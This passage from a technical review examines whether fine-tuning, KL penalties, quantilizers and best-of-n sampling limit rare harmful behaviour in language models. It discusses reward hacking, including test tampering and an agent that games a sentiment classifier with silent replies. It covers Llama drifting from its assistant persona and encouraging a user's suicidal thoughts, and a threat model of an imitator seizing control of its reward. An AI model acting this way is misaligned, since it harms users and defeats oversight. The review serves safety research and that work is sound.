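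Their remedy is a different kind of supervised fine-tuning. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many outcomes from the same source in random order, and the loss is computed only on the outcomes. When the model predicts the first outcome, it has only the description, so it does best by matching the distribution across the whole population. By the tenth, it has nine outcomes from the same source and does best by updating on them. The data cover more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, poems in a given form and draws from random number generators.

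The table gives averages over three families of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The first column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution of answers, where lower is better. The other columns show how many different valid answers the model gave in 100 attempts at tasks such as generating data in a set format.

| Model | Divergence | Valid answers, description only | Valid answers, with three examples |
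|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from base | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from instruction-tuned | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether tuning erases the distribution. Training from the tuned weights worked almost as well as training from the base model. The test tasks came from different sources than the training data, and about 39,000 training sequences are far too few to teach a model what people around the world think about unrelated questions. The tuned weights must therefore still have contained most of the needed knowledge, and the training mainly changed how the model used it.

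Models trained this way scored about the same as their base models on questions with one right answer, and generally worse than the instruction-tuned versions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that being the best at chat may conflict with matching distributions, so users might need a separate model for each. *PRISM* (2026), a method unrelated to the prompt set of the same name, is meant to avoid this trade-off by training a model to produce variety on demand. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on maths and code then keeps a wider range of solutions than it does after ordinary SFT.

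### How many words does tuning change?

The idea that tuning is shallow goes back to at least 2023. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated answers to 1,000 requests with tuned models, always taking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and preceding text and checked how high it ranked the tuned model's token. For Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the tokens were also ranked first by the base model, and 92.2% were in its top three.

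Across three pairs of base and tuned models, Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices. These were mostly stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they were more common early in an answer. The researchers also showed that a base model can act as an assistant without tuning. With a short instruction and three sample answers in the prompt, base models matched or beat some tuned models on their tests.

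The token counts understate how much tuning narrows a model. Suppose a base model gives "great" 30% of the probability and the tuned model gives it 99%. If both rank it first, the method records no change. Each comparison also starts from text that the tuned model wrote. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking!", a base model will continue it much as an assistant would, so a few changed tokens at the start can determine the rest of the reply.

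The method tests whether the tuned model's answers are plausible under the base model, but not whether the tuned model could still produce the base model's other answers. Kang and colleagues later tested something closer to the second question. They found that tuned models predict human replies much worse than their own, while base models predict both about equally well. A tuned model's text can therefore be fairly likely under the base model even though human text is unlikely under the tuned model.

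### The assistant as one character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe post-training as selecting one character from those the model learned in pretraining, which implies that the other characters should still be there. Part of their evidence comes from the assistant's slips, such as when Claude told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A developer is unlikely to have trained Claude to say this, but it is an ordinary thing for a human character in a text to say.

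Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for these characters in the models' internal activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each role into one vector. The direction along which these vectors differed most was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical and theatrical characters at one end to evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end.

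The directions in the public base version of Gemma 2 27B were nearly identical to those in the tuned model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the tuned model probably inherited this map of characters from pretraining. But in this test the base model read answers that the tuned model had written, so the result shows that both models distinguish the same characters when reading, not that the tuned model can still write as all of them.

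Steering gives better evidence on this question. Shifting the models' activations slightly away from the assistant character made them readier to take on a role fully and stop identifying themselves as an AI. Models can also drift this way without steering. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced such responses without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues describe post-training as tethering a model only loosely to its assistant character.

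So other characters survive tuning, but this doesn't show that the whole human distribution does. The directions that separate the characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary chat, and a model can change character and still give every user the same answer in that character. Steering further from the assistant often produced a mystical, theatrical voice rather than that of a typical member of the public.

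## What does staying close to the base model in KL divergence guarantee?

A small KL divergence from a trusted model limits how far a tuned model's behaviour can move on average, but not how much more likely any one act can become. This is a serious gap for safety, because the acts people fear most are ones a trusted model would almost never take. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling do limit how much more likely each act can become.

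### Limits that hold for every act

A quantilizer samples only from the highest-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution $D$. To make the remaining probabilities sum to 1 it divides them by $q$, so its own distribution $Q$ satisfies $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for all actions. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

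With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times what the trusted distribution would cause. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm does better than quantilizing.

Suppose a disastrous action has a one-in-a-billion probability under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes that action with probability at most one in ten million.

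Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. The sampler can only pick an output that it drew, and the chance of drawing a given output at least once in $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its chance in one draw. With $n = 100$, the disastrous act again has at most a one in ten million chance of happening on each try, however high the reward model scores it.

The quantilizer's bound counts only harm, so a quantilizer can be very harmful even when the trusted distribution's overall results look acceptable. Suppose that 99% of people's actions each do one unit of good that the score leaves out, while the other 1% each do 99 units of harm that it also leaves out. These effects cancel on average, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may pick only from the harmful 1% and do 99 units of harm every time. The bound still holds, because people's average harm is 0.99 units and the bound allows 100 times that. Carey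 proves that if the effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily good or bad, and all we know is their average among people, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a flawed stand-in for the real goal. In each, a reinforcement learner scored high but did badly at the real goal, and the quantilizers beat it. A quantilizer clearly did better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping-robot task, with $q = 0.01$. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The networks learned from a few hundred to a few thousand human games, so they only approximated the distributions in the proof.

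The bound is also relative to the trusted distribution. If the disastrous act has a one in a thousand chance under that distribution, $q = 0.01$ allows it up to 10% of the time. When the distribution is a language model, nobody can verify a rate of one in a billion by sampling, and the model can write some things that a good person would not do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good and very capable scientist. A best-of-n system is more likely to sample such a character as n grows, and the character's plans may well score highest.

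### What a KL budget allows

Now suppose that the only rule is that the policy's KL divergence from the trusted model must stay within a budget of $K$ nats. Let the act have probability $\varepsilon$ under the trusted model and $p$ under the policy. The cheapest way to raise $p$ is to leave everything else in its original proportions, and the divergence is then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

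Setting this equal to $K$ and solving for $p$ gives the highest probability allowed. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is 20.7, so making the act certain requires a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. A policy that takes the act with probability $p$ requires slightly less than $p$ times that amount.

The table compares the limits. For best-of-n, it uses a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The formula gives the divergence from the original model as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats.

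| Rule | KL divergence, at most | Highest chance of a one-in-a-billion act |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10 million |
| Best of 60,000 samples | 10 nats | 1 in 17,000 |
| KL budget alone | 1 nat | 6% |
| KL budget alone | 4.6 nats | 25% |
| KL budget alone | 10 nats | 52% |
| KL budget alone | 20 nats | 97% |

The quantilizer is at most 4.6 nats from the trusted distribution, but another policy exactly 4.6 nats away could take the disastrous act a quarter of the time. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the trusted distribution, weighting each act by how often the policy takes it. Making an act ten times more likely adds only 2.3 nats to its log ratio.

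These figures are the worst case. A policy reaches them only if something, such as a mistaken reward, pushes it towards that act and no other changes use up part of the divergence. In most tuned models, much of the divergence comes from harmless changes of style, so a divergence of 10 nats is not a sign that a model is dangerous, though it is too large to rule the danger out.

KL divergence still has an advantage over some other distances, because any finite limit on it rules out actions that the trusted model never takes. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let a policy take such an action 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, and these are the ones to worry about if the reward is flawed.

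### Long tasks

The KL divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so it grows with length. Suppose the base model takes some act one time in a billion, and the tuned policy diverges from it by an average of 0.01 nats per token. Over a reply of 100 tokens, the divergence comes to 1 nat, and the policy could take the act up to 6% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, it comes to 10 nats, and the limit rises to 52%. After about 2,100 tokens, the policy could take the act every time.

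The policy can spread its divergence unevenly. A coding agent that writes 100,000 tokens at an average of 0.001 nats per token has a total divergence of 100 nats. It could match the trusted model exactly almost everywhere and still be certain to commit four acts that each had a one-in-a-billion chance under the trusted model. The per-token average would look reassuring, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

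Quantilizers have the same problem if they quantilize each step of a task separately. Suppose a plan has nine steps and people take each one one time in ten, so they complete the plan once in a billion tries. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chooses afresh at each step could take all nine steps every time. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing whole plans instead keeps the bound, but then someone has to sample and score complete plans, which takes more work as tasks get longer.

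### When the penalty does cap the ratio

Developers usually subtract a penalty with a weight $\beta$ instead of setting a fixed budget. The best policy under that objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers. This average can't be smaller than $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, so if the reward has a highest and a lowest value,

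$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The one-in-a-billion act then happens at most once in 45,000 tries, while a KL budget of 10 nats alone would allow it 52% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$ the cap is $e^{100}$, which is too large to limit the act's probability.

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a second cap applies that doesn't depend on $\beta$. If the reference model is right a fraction $s$ of the time, $Z$ is at least $s\,e^{1/\beta}$, so the best policy makes no answer more than $1/s$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. The same limit holds for a quantilizer with $q = s$. For example, if the reference model passes a set of software tests 10% of the time, the best policy makes any given way of passing at most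 ten times as common, even with a tiny $\beta$.

This protection is weakest on hard tasks. Suppose the reference passes the tests once in a million attempts, and one in every thousand of those passes comes from tampering with the tests. The reference then tampers once in a billion attempts. At $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy passes nearly every time and tampers once in a thousand attempts, a million times as often as the reference. This case is probably common, because reinforcement learning is most useful on tasks that the reference model usually fails.

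Both caps hold for the best policy, but real training may stop well short of it. Suppose the reference passes 10% of the time, $\beta = 0.1$, and the one-in-a-billion act also earns full reward. The best policy scores 0.77 on the penalised objective and takes the act about once in a hundred million tries. A policy that takes the act 30% of the time and otherwise passes honestly scores 0.28, which is still better than the reference's 0.10. Improving the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays small during training.

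### Too much optimization against a reward model

Reward models in RLHF usually give scores with no fixed range, and some of their scores are wrong. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy is optimized hard against such a model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels and optimized language models against these imperfect copies. They could then score every answer with the gold reward.

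The gold reward first rose with the distance from the starting model and then fell, while the score from the copy kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

for best-of-n sampling, and $d\,(a - b\ln d)$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the best result comes at 3 nats, for example, the whole gain has gone by 12. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it a real prediction and not just a curve drawn through known points.

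They also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL distance. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training sooner would, though they warned that this finding could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, so KL distances aren't directly comparable across methods. The table above shows one reason to expect this, which is that KL doesn't measure which answers have changed or by what factor.

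DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still be over-optimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula relating quality to KL divergence in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, even though the DPO loss includes a KL penalty. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

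How far is it safe to go, then? Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget and $p$ the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt, they prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

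$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $\sqrt{2K}$ part comes from best-of-n sampling. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average, and picking it takes about $\ln n$ nats of KL divergence. The amount of data matters because a policy can't reliably choose among more answers than the comparisons cover. With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the second term is 7.6 nats. Divergence beyond that doesn't improve quality further and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 2.3 nats.

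Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain that a reward model can support depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The gain grew as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which fitted much better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, they couldn't distinguish this from growth proportional to $\ln M$. They selected among answers they had already sampled and trained no policy, so it is unclear whether the budget transfers to reinforcement learning.

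These experiments also measure average quality and provide little evidence about rare disasters. Aouad and colleagues evaluated about a million answers, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each answer would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at all.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can make RLHF work when the reward is wrong. It writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows. Incomes and stock market losses are common examples, while a normal distribution has a light tail.

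If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that exploits larger errors, with rewards above a million, needs to produce such answers only once in 100,000 times for the same gain, and its divergence is 0.0003 nats.

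Almost all of this policy's answers are the same as the reference's, so the average true value hardly changes if it has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. If the reward instead has a light tail, where the chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the average reward by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

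Their positive result covers errors that have a light tail and are independent of true value. The factor $e^{U/\beta}$ in the best policy then splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, and the policy favours truly better answers as strongly as if there were no error. As $\beta$ shrinks, the true value grows without limit. Some of the divergence still goes on chasing errors. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with the same spread, a budget of 10 nats raises the true value by 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for a perfect reward. (The theorem's wording allows exponential tails too, but for those the objective has no finite maximum once $\beta$ is small enough, so the error needs a somewhat thinner tail than that.)

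The weakest assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true value. Suppose the reward model can overrate only answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all others correctly. Selecting for a very high reward then mostly selects these overrated answers, and the true value levels off at no more than one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues use a similar example to show that light tails alone aren't enough.

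"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, Starling's rewards looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards also looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely finds extremes, the paper also searched for token sequences with the highest possible reward from Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so unlikely under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

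Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the current problem, at least for these two models. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light tails in the total reward only suggest light tails in the error. The theorem also doesn't apply to rewards with a fixed range, such as the right-or-wrong rewards used in RLVR. Developers could cap other rewards, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of its losses.

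Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward decline. It would have risen steadily if the errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, so at least one of those conditions failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think independence is more likely to have failed, with the errors that raise scores most occurring in bad answers. They conclude that something other than the KL penalty must explain much of RLHF's success so far.

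### Imitators that can't rule things out

All the bounds so far are relative to the model in the KL term, which only imitates the people the developers trust. Cohen and colleagues argue that the difference between the model and those people can undo the guarantee even when the imitation is excellent.

Part of the reason is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Two distributions can both be close to a third while one is infinitely far from the other. Suppose trusted people never take some action and an imitator takes it with probability one in a billion. The divergence from the people to the imitator, which is the direction pretraining minimises, is a billionth of a nat. A policy within 1 nat of the imitator can take the action about 6% of the time, and its divergence from the people is infinite.

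Their main theorem explains why a careful imitator would give some probability to acts that nobody took. It concerns an ideal learner called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts human behaviour well can be extended with an instruction to start maximising reward when some event occurs that has never occurred before. The longer program predicts all the past data equally well, so it loses weight only for its extra length.

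If the added instruction takes 50 bits, the imitator must give the altered program at least $2^{-50}$ of the weight that it gives the original. When the event occurs, a policy can therefore switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence of at most about 35 nats, no matter how long it continues. The theorem guarantees such a policy for any simple event that hasn't happened before, with reward as close to the maximum as you like, regardless of how safe the imitated people were.

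A developer who collected vastly more human data could loosen the KL limit only very slightly, because simple new events never run out. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, they trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open model that hadn't gone through post-training. The agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They first used the standard per-token KL penalty but couldn't tune it, because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They then built a network that couldn't exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

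The agents learned to send empty replies, because the classifier gives each one a neutral 0.5 and a conversation has room for many replies when both sides stay silent. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent diverged from the base model in the first few turns to become silent, and staying silent then added almost no further divergence. It also switched from double to single line breaks to fit in more rewards. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent became silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the plain Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL limit, and so less divergence per token, the agents were silent at least as often.

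With a KL budget of 10 nats, a tuned model can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they guess that their agent's KL divergence from human behaviour was larger than its divergence from the base model, Mixtral. They couldn't check this, but it is plausible. Web text includes worksheets and script templates with blank lines after each speaker's name, and Mixtral may have learned silence from those.

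The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, while staying close to it in KL divergence. It doesn't test the more alarming part of the theory, in which an agent recognises a new situation and uses it to seize control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's language models are far from ideal Bayesian learners and that the silent teacher is bad but not catastrophic. The theorem's relevance to current models depends on an analogy, that neural networks favour simple explanations as the ideal learner does.

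The proposed alternative is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted person that is still reasonably credible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. For the airline refund, suppose one hypothesis is 80% email and 20% phone, and another is 60% email, 30% phone and 10% forgery. The imitator emails 60% of the time, phones 20% of the time and never forges. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

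The imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would if the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, which is very likely when the threshold for keeping hypotheses is low enough. In that case, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person. Requests for help also become rarer over time. But the method requires keeping track of every credible hypothesis, and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, though they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

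Even if the base model perfectly imitated a trusted person, staying close to it in KL divergence would protect only against acts that the person never takes. If the person takes an act once in a billion tries, a policy 10 nats away from the base model can still take it about half the time.

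## Is a KL penalty what restrains deployed models in practice?

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that a KL penalty ties every cutting-edge language model to a purely predictive base policy. Since then, several developers have published training recipes with no such penalty. Where a recipe does include one, it often measures distance from a model that also changes during training.

### Which published recipes use a penalty

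Most of these recipes build on GRPO, which scores each answer against its group's average. The original version included a KL penalty. According to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty's reference was a fixed model such as the SFT checkpoint, while some later variants use the current policy instead.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far, so the restriction isn't necessary. This is a good reason to expect the penalty to get in the way, but it doesn't show that the penalty had no protective effect. A better defence of dropping it is that the system checks final answers against known ones instead of using a reward model, which policies learn to exploit.

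Other developers later removed the penalty too. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing it improved the model without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removal common practice and reports neither instability nor over-optimization. In 2026, *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study of models that answer questions by calling a search engine, set the penalty to zero, citing DAPO's argument.

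DeepSeek kept a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a weight of $\beta = 0.001$, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still includes a KL term, with a corrected estimator.

| Training recipe | Published | KL penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $\beta = 0.001$ | The latest policy, copied every 400 steps |
| DAPO | March 2025 | None | None |
| MiMo | May 2025 | None | None |
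| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | None | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | A reference policy |
| Search agents | April 2026 | None | None |

So the claim by Cohen and colleagues no longer holds for open models in general. Outsiders can't check it for the most widely used closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the penalty weight or reference policy for their current models. The developers of DAPO complained that OpenAI had concealed the key training details of o1, its first reasoning model.

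*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that shows why developers want to remove the penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model was first trained with $\beta = 0.001$ and the starting model as the reference. Training then continued in two separate runs, one with the same penalty and one without. In the run with the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, and its score on the 2024 AIME problems stopped improving much. A weight of 0.001 was enough to undo part of the earlier training, so a penalty against a fixed reference can restrain a policy strongly.

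The evidence on whether training needs the penalty to stay stable is mixed. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rose during training. But these were small models trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the training samples. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that when the penalty was too small, a model trained to judge answers tended to collapse onto a few kinds of test question. In the search-agent study, however, training collapsed even with a penalty. Developers mostly discuss the penalty as a way to stabilise training, and a setting chosen for stability may be far too weak to limit rare behaviour.

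Doubts about the penalty predate reasoning models. In the discussion under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the post's author recalled that Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant mentioned in passing that the penalty might be irrelevant. A commenter recalled that OpenAI mixed further training on the original web text into the reinforcement learning for its early InstructGPT models, and compared this to a KL penalty. Unlike the usual penalty, this mixing pulls the model towards human text rather than the SFT model. These are recollections in a comment thread, but they suggest that the penalty was never the only restraint, even in early RLHF.

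### Distance from what?

A penalty against the SFT model doesn't limit the distance from the base model. Suppose the base model takes some act once in a billion answers, SFT raises this to once in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to one in ten. The policy's divergence is only 0.37 nats from the SFT model but 1.75 nats from the base model, and the act has become a hundred million times more likely than in the base model. But if the SFT examples make a harmful act much rarer than it was in web text, the SFT model is a better reference than the base model.

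DeepSeek trained R1 with two rounds of SFT, each followed by reinforcement learning. The first round trained the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning, and the second used sampled and filtered answers along with other data. Any changes from the second SFT round became part of the new starting point, so the KL penalty in the next stage did not apply to them.

A moving reference restrains the policy even less. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which makes 26 periods. If the probability of an act doubles in each period, it grows by a factor of $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, so an act that starts at one in a billion ends at 6.7%. The divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.014 nats, but the divergence from the starting model reaches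 1.14 nats. Nothing suggests that any harmful act became more likely in this way in R1-Zero. The calculation shows only that a penalty against a moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, not how far it can move in total.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses KL divergence to limit single updates. Its developers generate a large batch of answers and update the model several times on parts of that batch, so the model gradually drifts from the policy that produced the answers. They measure this drift and leave out low-reward answers for which it has become too large. This keeps the updates reliable but doesn't measure how far the model has moved since pretraining.

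The way developers compute the penalty matters too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that standard RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the training loss. In DeepSeek-R1, the term for each sampled token is

$$\rho - \ln\rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}.$$

If training has made a token 1,000 times more likely than under the reference, $\rho$ is 0.001. The term's derivative with respect to the token's log-probability is $1-\rho$, so the penalty pushes the token down with a strength of 0.999. If training has made the token 1,000 times less likely, $\rho$ is 1,000 and the penalty pushes it up with a strength of 999. Used this way, the formula mainly keeps tokens that were likely under the reference from becoming rare. It does little to stop a very unlikely token from becoming common, which is the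 change that matters most for safety.

The corrected estimate in DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies the term by the current policy's probability divided by that of the policy that generated the sample. When this ratio is near 1, the strength is about 6.9 in both directions. Both versions are then multiplied by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.001, the original version pushes a newly common token down with a strength of at most 0.001, while the reward typically pushes with a strength of around 1. But the penalty acts on every token in a consistent direction, and its pull on tokens that have become rare has no upper limit. This may be why such a small weight pulled the Skywork model back so strongly.

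### Starting weights and the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. An act with a fixed one-in-a-billion chance per answer would have had only about a 0.5% chance of occurring even once. An act with a one-in-100,000 chance would have occurred about 53 times, and training could have reinforced it each time. The starting weights therefore protect well against extremely rare acts but poorly against merely unusual ones. This protection also weakens during training, because reinforcing one unusual habit can make a rarer one built on it more likely.

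*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how far SFT and GRPO move a model from its starting point. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with each method on maths, science questions and tool use, across dozens of settings, and also tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO runs used a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO models had moved less in KL divergence from the starting model, and their scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models' scores fell much more, especially after training on maths.

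Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to who writes the training answers. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, behaved like GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by others behaved like SFT. In a small image-recognition experiment, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore keep a model close to its starting point, though it often doesn't when the answers come from another source.

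Their theory explains why omitting the penalty need not be disastrous. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. If the model could represent any distribution, this policy would be the filtered model, which is the starting distribution with the wrong answers removed. Right-or-wrong rewards cap the likelihood ratios of the best penalised policy, and in this case the same cap would hold without a penalty, though it would still be weakest on the hardest tasks.

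This result has three limitations. The starting model was already tuned, so the experiments show that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to an assistant, not to human text. The benchmarks test knowledge and skill, not how moderately a model acts. Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody has tested the relationship at the scale of the largest models.

Their main measure is the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, from the starting model to the trained one. If the trained model does something new 1% of the time and otherwise copies the starting model, this divergence is only 0.01 nats, even if the starting model would never have done the new thing. They found that forward KL predicted forgetting best, which makes sense because forgetting means no longer doing what the starting model did, but safety depends at least as much on what the trained model has started to do.

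*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but explains it differently, so the cause remains open. It treats SFT as minimising forward KL to the best policy and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. In a simulation with bell curves, reinforcement learning forgot less when the starting distribution had several peaks, but SFT could forget less when there was only one peak.

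Training can narrow a model over time even when the reward favours no answer over another. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives the same reward for everything it writes. Each update is based on a limited sample, so it shifts the probabilities at random. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and an update moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 bits either way. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the updates, entropy falls on average, though individual updates may raise it.

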